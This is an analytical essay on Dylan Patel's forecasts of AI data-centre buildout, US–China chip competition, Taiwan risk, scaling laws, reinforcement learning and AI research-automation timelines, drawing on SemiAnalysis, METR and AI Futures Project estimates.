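Patel's 2025 forecast that OpenAI would have about ten gigawatts "in a few years" now looks too cautious. In March 2026 he expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to reach ten by the end of 2027, just over two years after the interview. In August he estimated that OpenAI had started the year with two gigawatts of computing equipment and Anthropic with slightly less, and that each would end it with more than five. These are all SemiAnalysis estimates, and Anthropic's figures include the computers Amazon uses to run Anthropic's models for Amazon's cloud customers.

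He also correctly predicted that America would not build a single ten-gigawatt site for a while. In Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, the largest operating site was Musk's Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment. The labs are growing by using many sites at once.

Forecasts differ on how much data-centre capacity builders will finish in 2027. Discussing SemiAnalysis' forecast of 43 gigawatts on the *All-In* podcast, the investor Brad Gerstner said his hunch was about 25. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) replied in *Datacenters 2027* by forecasting more than 50 gigawatts worldwide, about as much as the entire data-centre industry had built by 2024.

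They published pictures of 40 campuses that are due in 2027 and total more than 24 gigawatts. Most were over half finished and already had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. Several hundred other sites were well advanced, and customers had signed just under $1 trillion of binding leases since January. If the 40 campuses open on time, they will nearly reach Gerstner's total by themselves. He can be right only if many of the 40 are late and most of the other sites add very little.

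SemiAnalysis has the better evidence about buildings, but finished buildings may still lack chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues themselves ask whether there will be too many data centres in 2027 because memory and processors have become the tighter limit. Delays to American sites were also one reason SemiAnalysis cut its spending forecast in November. Gerstner's number could prove too low for buildings but more accurate for working computers.

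### China

Patel told Invest Like the Best that without AI, China would overtake the United States as the leading power by the end of the decade. He said America has too much debt, slow and expensive supply chains, and a population that is increasingly divided politically. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, he said, Americans will fight over a fixed amount of wealth.

Even if Patel is right about what America needs, that is no reason to think AI will provide it. In the short run the buildout may make the debt problem worse. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5% by October 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects the demand for capital to push rates higher. Patel also repeated a more cheerful view from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told him that America is rich because it exported the labour and kept the value. If Huang is right, slow factories at home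 matter less than Patel fears.

China's strategy is to make everything itself. Patel said it had put at least $400–500 billion into semiconductors over ten years. Its national chip fund has raised much less, about 690 billion yuan (just under $100 billion) in three rounds since 2014. Patel's total also includes state-owned companies, tax breaks, free land and spending by provincial governments, which are hard to measure and easily double-counted. But the national fund alone is nearly twice the roughly $53 billion that America's CHIPS Act provided in 2022, so his comparison between the two countries holds even with the lower number.

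He also said that China could build a ten-gigawatt data centre in a few years if it wanted to, because it has plenty of power and builds faster than even Musk, but that it would have trouble filling it with chips. In 2022, by his estimate, China was adding 30–35% of the world's new computing power. By August 2026 it was adding less than 10%, while America added 70%. He attributes part of the change to American export controls and the rest to American investors' greater willingness to bet on start-ups.

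These shares count chips by location, which understates what Chinese companies can use. In 2025 Patel ranked ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the second- or third-largest user of GPUs in the world, and much of what Chinese companies buy ends up in countries such as Malaysia. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required companies to have a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects to take twice as long between major models, a year or more, if it loses all access to these data centres.

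Dylan Patel expects China to have no more than 30 gigawatts of AI computing equipment in 2028, out of more than 200 worldwide. Chinese factories would supply 5–10 gigawatts that year. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, he called it "completely reasonable", though if most of the chips were Chinese, they would do only as much work as 20 gigawatts of American ones. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast that the world will add 90–100 gigawatts in 2029, because China's share of the annual additions would have to rise from a small fraction to about half in one year.

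In March 2026 Dylan Patel accepted Dwarkesh Patel's summary that fast timelines favour America and long ones favour China. If AI earns good returns soon, American companies can keep reinvesting in computing power that China can't match. If the returns disappoint or take until 2035, China has time to finish its own supply chain. He thinks China will be making its own older-style lithography machines by 2030 and will have working EUV machines, but not in large numbers. He added that America could win without human-level AI, as long as the data centres pay for themselves.

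America's lead in computing power may also matter less than it seems. Patel says the leading Chinese labs other than ByteDance have models that are not far behind, though each lab has only 100–200 megawatts, at most 4% of what he expects Anthropic to have by the end of 2026.

### Taiwan

These forecasts all assume that TSMC keeps producing chips. In 2025 Patel said that if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, or took control of it politically, the American economy would go into free fall, because the United States couldn't make cars or refrigerators without Taiwanese chips, let alone AI data centres.

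In March 2026, Patel estimated that without Taiwan the world could add perhaps 10–20 gigawatts of AI chips a year at the end of the decade, using factories owned by Intel and Samsung, compared with the 200 he thought possible otherwise. Existing data centres would keep running. Flying TSMC's engineers to Arizona would not help for years, because they would have to build new factories, and the machines for those factories contain Taiwanese chips.

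Patel told Latent Space that he thinks an invasion of Taiwan is less likely than political action that destabilizes it without a war. He suggested that Americans should want the party friendlier to China to win Taiwan's elections. A victory for that party might satisfy Beijing, while TSMC would still have to obey American export controls because it relies on American equipment and banks.

He finds investors inconsistent about the danger. Some refuse to buy TSMC's shares because of it but own Apple, which could not make its products without TSMC. Musk has ordered the chips for his robots from a Samsung factory in Texas, and Patel thinks fear of losing Taiwan is one of the reasons.

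## What more computing power buys, and how it bears on AI timelines

Chips and electricity are worth competing for only if more computing power keeps producing better models and people keep paying for the improvement. Those are Patel's first two premises, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

### What one step buys

Patel's tenfold rule on Invest Like the Best assumes that the model's design stays the same. A scaling law of this kind has the form error ∝ C^−0.05, where C is computing power and error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted an exponent of about this size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, cutting it by about 11%, and another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 11% again. Halving the error takes about a million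 times the computing power.

Patel denied that this was a steeply diminishing return, though it looks like one. If a step in ability is like the gap between a 6-year-old worker and a 16-year-old, it could cost ten times as much and be worth more than ten times as much. But the curve doesn't show that 11% less error is equivalent to ten years of growing up, and nobody has a similar curve for value.

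The second premise also gets harder to satisfy with each step. Suppose a lab spends $50 billion on one step and earns $100 billion from it. The next step costs $500 billion, so the lab has to earn five times as much from it just to break even. If it only breaks even, it has to earn ten times as much from each later step as from the one before to keep breaking even.

Patel's figure of $2 trillion for the wages of the world's software developers gives some idea of how long spending could keep growing. Two tenfold steps up from $50 billion is $5 trillion, or $1 trillion a year over five years, which is half of that wage bill. Patel thinks developers with AI might build five or ten times as much software, which would leave room for more spending. But he conceded in August 2026 that adding a million software engineers would also lower the price of each engineer.

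Patel's estimates of what better models are worth are guesses. In March 2026 he thought people would never have spent more than a few billion dollars, or perhaps tens of billions, on GPT-4's tokens, compared with more than $100 billion for GPT-5.4. In April he told Invest Like the Best that Anthropic's Mythos might earn $500 billion if there were enough computing power to run it, compared with $100 billion for models like the earlier Opus 4.6. That would be a fivefold rise in earnings, which wouldn't keep up with a tenfold rise in cost for long.

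His own firm, SemiAnalysis, is better evidence. It spent tens of thousands of dollars on AI in 2025, and by April 2026 it was spending at a rate of $7 million a year, more than a quarter of its $25 million salary bill. With a few thousand dollars of tokens, one employee built a program that labels the materials in microscope images of chips, which he said had been a whole team's job at Intel. SemiAnalysis is an unusually keen customer, though. One of its economists graded about 2,000 tasks from American labour statistics and found that AI could do about 3% of them. When O'Shaughnessy asked Patel what he most wished he knew, he said how much value the tokens create, which he called "hard to quantify and measure".

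### Serving limits and token demand

Although the scaling law still held, Patel didn't think in 2025 that labs should simply build the largest model they could. OpenAI had tried that with GPT-4.5. He considered it quite a bit smarter than its predecessors, but OpenAI couldn't serve it at a reasonable speed or cost. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem, since its revenue came from Sonnet rather than the larger, better Opus. Patel had access to Opus but used Sonnet far more because it saved him time.

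OpenAI therefore made its models smaller. GPT-4 Turbo was less than half the size of GPT-4, GPT-4o was smaller still, and GPT-5 was about the same size as GPT-4o. The smaller models let OpenAI serve more people, who then had time to find uses for them. Customers who wanted more intelligence could have the model spend longer reasoning, which uses more computing power but doesn't require a bigger model.

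O'Shaughnessy had heard that demand for tokens was doubling every two months, which is 64-fold growth in a year. If a lab's power supply triples over the same year, each token has to use about one twenty-first as much power to meet that demand. That is possible for a fixed level of quality, since Patel put the fall in cost at around 60-fold a year in Sequoia's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*. But customers keep moving to better models, which uses up much of the saving.

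They moved sooner than he expected. In March 2026 he said that all the revenue now came from the best models, the opposite of what he had described six months earlier. Mythos was much larger than previous models, and Anthropic charged five to ten times as much per token for it. Patel said it was still cheaper for most tasks because it needed far fewer tokens to finish them.

He called Mythos "proof that the scaling laws still work". Mythos is good evidence that a larger model can be much better and still be practical to run. It does not show how much of the improvement came from size, because Anthropic was also improving its algorithms and training.

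### Reinforcement learning

The other obstacle to building bigger models was a shortage of text. A lab can spend extra computing power on a bigger model or on more data, and by 2025, Patel said, labs had used most of the text on the internet. He argued that if a lab enlarges a model without adding data, the model memorizes its training data instead of learning general rules. Plenty of video, images and audio remained, but labs had hardly used them because of the cost.

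Reinforcement learning offered a way round this, because the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks. About 40 start-ups around San Francisco were building practice environments for the labs. One imitated Amazon's shop, where the model had to find and buy the right deodorant. In others, it had to tidy a table of addresses or diagnose a medical case, with a second model grading the answer. When a mathematics puzzle was too hard, the lab supplied an easier one first. Patel thought the labs had only "thrown the first ball" and that this kind of training would eventually take most of their computing power.

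*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), published soon after the interview, found a limit to these gains. In experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, success followed an S-shaped curve, rising predictably with computing power and then flattening towards a ceiling. Some training methods had higher ceilings than others, but many adjustments only changed how fast a run got there. On a fixed set of tasks, ten times the computing power therefore eventually adds very little, and the lab needs new tasks, a better method or a better starting model. This fits Patel's emphasis on building environments. If he was right that reinforcement learning was at an early stage, it was because most environments didn't exist yet.

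The starting model matters too. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared open models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals solved more problems when given a great many attempts. This suggests the training mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Labs now use far more of this training, so the result may not hold for their current models, but it supports Patel's view that pre-training is "the base of everything".

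In August 2026 Dylan Patel said that pre-training Mythos had used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, and that reinforcement learning used even less at any one site. Dwarkesh Patel suspected that reinforcement learning used more computing power in total. Dylan Patel replied that the stages run one after another, and that generating more attempts doesn't necessarily improve the model. Reinforcement learning may still come to dominate, but by his account a lab with several gigawatts couldn't yet use most of that power to train a single model.

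### Patel's timeline and how it changed

In the 2025 interview, Patel said he expected AI to become smarter than humans, though not "anytime soon". He was confident that what he called "digital God" would arrive eventually, but he said he didn't know whether it would take 5 years, 10, 100 or 1,000. He quoted Altman, who was more bullish, as expecting human-level AI in less than a thousand days, or by about mid-2028.

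The range is wide partly because his standard was high. He thought an AI better than people in every way would need a body and a sense of touch, and he compared today's models unfavourably with his brother's baby, who was learning about its fingers by putting them in its mouth. An AI that could do all office work but couldn't handle a wine glass would not meet this standard, though many forecasters would consider it the most important milestone. Patel thought the economy would "skyrocket" long before digital God arrived, through dull work like moving companies off old mainframes and replacing spreadsheets that serve as databases.

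By March 2026 Patel was saying that "there is some sense that we're in a fast takeoff". He meant that the labs' revenue was compounding fast enough to affect economic growth, and added that he didn't know what "fast timelines" meant. In April he said that Anthropic's models had gone from the equivalent of a fairly new software engineer to a very experienced one in two months. He was judging by benchmarks and hadn't been able to use Mythos himself.

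In August he went much further, saying that he and Dwarkesh Patel believed the models were capable of a straight takeoff, meaning that AI rapidly improves itself. He now hoped that regulation, interest rates, bans on data centres and labs holding back their best models would slow it down. In 2025 he had expected the difficulty of the problem to do that. He still gave no date, and he was talking to a friend who is more bullish than he is, but his view had changed a lot in eleven months.

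Some of his examples of a slowdown were temporary. He complained that OpenAI hadn't released its Astra model, but by November Artificial Analysis (2026) was ranking a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, ahead of Google's newest model (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

Patel was also cautious about robots in 2025, when he said the field hadn't "even left the dugout". A robot couldn't swirl a glass of wine, but he thought it would be tremendously valuable if it could just recognize an object, pick it up and put it in the right place. In April 2026 he predicted breakthroughs within 6 to 18 months that would let a robot learn a job from a few examples. The simpler skill of picking and placing objects came first. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines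 with 96% success. A trial on one kind of job doesn't establish that robots can learn new ones quickly, and the 18 months Patel allowed don't end until October 2027.

### From gigawatts to a timeline

To use a construction forecast in an AI timeline, one has to multiply the power a lab can use by the computing each watt delivers, the share of that computing that goes to research and training, and the efficiency of the algorithms.

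These rough values come from the August conversation. The labs' power triples each year. Dwarkesh Patel said their raw computing grows four- to fivefold a year, so computing per watt must grow about 1.5-fold. He imagined a lab raising the share of its computing used for research and training from 60% to 70%, which adds a factor of 1.17, though a lab can't keep doing that for long. He also said that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Multiplying these four factors gives about 16, or 1.2 tenfold steps in a year.

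If delays cut the growth in power from 3 to 1.5, the product drops to about 8, or 0.9 of a step, so progress is a quarter slower. In practice the loss would be bigger, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on the same chips. Patel said in 2025 that labs need millions of GPUs mainly because nobody knows which of their ideas will work.

Dwarkesh Patel's own example shows that tripling can't last. In it, OpenAI and Anthropic each start with 2 gigawatts of computing equipment and triple that every year. The table compares the result with Dylan Patel's forecast of what the whole world will add.

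| Year | Each lab at year end (GW) | Both labs (GW) | New for both that year (GW) | World adds (GW) | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 4 | – | – | – |
| 2026 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 27% |
| 2027 | 18 | 36 | 24 | 50 | 48% |
| 2028 | 54 | 108 | 72 | 70 | 103% |

The first two years agree well with Dylan Patel's estimates that the labs are taking about 30% of new capacity in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. In 2028 they would need slightly more than all the capacity the world adds. Patel thought even 70–80% would be difficult, because Google, Meta and Amazon might not want to sell that much and the labs would have to pay two to four times the usual rent. If the labs took 75%, each would end 2028 with about 44 gigawatts, two and a half times its total a year earlier. If they took half, their capacity would only double. SemiAnalysis has since cut its forecast of how much computing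 power the labs will add, so even this may be too high.

Labs could make up some of the difference. They could outbid other tenants for chips already in use. Patel says that the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so a lab that doubled its electricity supply could triple its computing power if the new chips were efficient enough. Labs could also shift computing power away from customers. He put the split in August at about 50% for research, 10% for developing models and 40% for inference. He expected inference's share to fall, because a lab might gain more by improving its next model than by selling tokens.

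He thought this had already begun at Anthropic, which was adding more computing power each month while its monthly gain in revenue had levelled off. This is weak evidence because, by his own account, Anthropic was also holding back its best model, which would have the same effect on revenue.

### AI that does the research

Algorithms could improve faster if AI takes over the work of improving them. Patel barely considered this in 2025. When O'Shaughnessy raised it, Patel talked about why a top researcher might be worth a billion dollars, because someone who makes models 5% more efficient saves 5% of the cost of training and of serving every customer. By April 2026 he thought that AI had made ideas easy to implement, and that the hard part was now choosing which ones deserved the computing power. He credited this with shortening the gap between model releases from six months to two.

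The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to forecast dates from such changes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable targets was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. They expected slower growth in training compute to hold progress back further, before counting any help from AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) nevertheless moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder up from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a lab would rather keep than its human software engineers.

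In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a big revision to their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, which they urge. Once it arrives, a lab would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

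Their main reason was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). The investigation found that since October 2025 a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had been rising by roughly 29 points a year, about 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, which gives the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues use. Their earlier model had given a less than 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

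The estimate is uncertain. METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard the test questions are assumed to be, and the 80% is explicitly a guess. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own data, so the results could all be wrong together even if they broadly agree.

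METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the acceleration, though 凤凰网 notes that the public version of METR's report omits the supporting evidence. If METR is right, faster construction explains little of the November revision. The forecast still depends on computing power continuing to grow. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model that estimates when coding will be automated from the "effective compute" required, a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms. The simpler extrapolations also extend trends from years when the labs' computing power was growing very fast.

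OpenAI expects to take longer, and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its figures for code and experiments suggest, and said people still choose the priorities.

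A follow-up two months later, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, twice the share in March. Their success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those writing inference code. That failure rate seems inconsistent with Patel's very experienced engineer, who could presumably write such code unsupervised.

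OpenAI's success rates don't depend directly on how many gigawatts it has, but its method of achieving those rates does. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Every agent uses computing power that could have served a customer, and the experiments it proposes need more computing power still.

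If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, it will come before the labs' electrical power has to stop tripling. If it is a year or two late, most of the gains will have to come from chips, algorithms and the AI researchers themselves.
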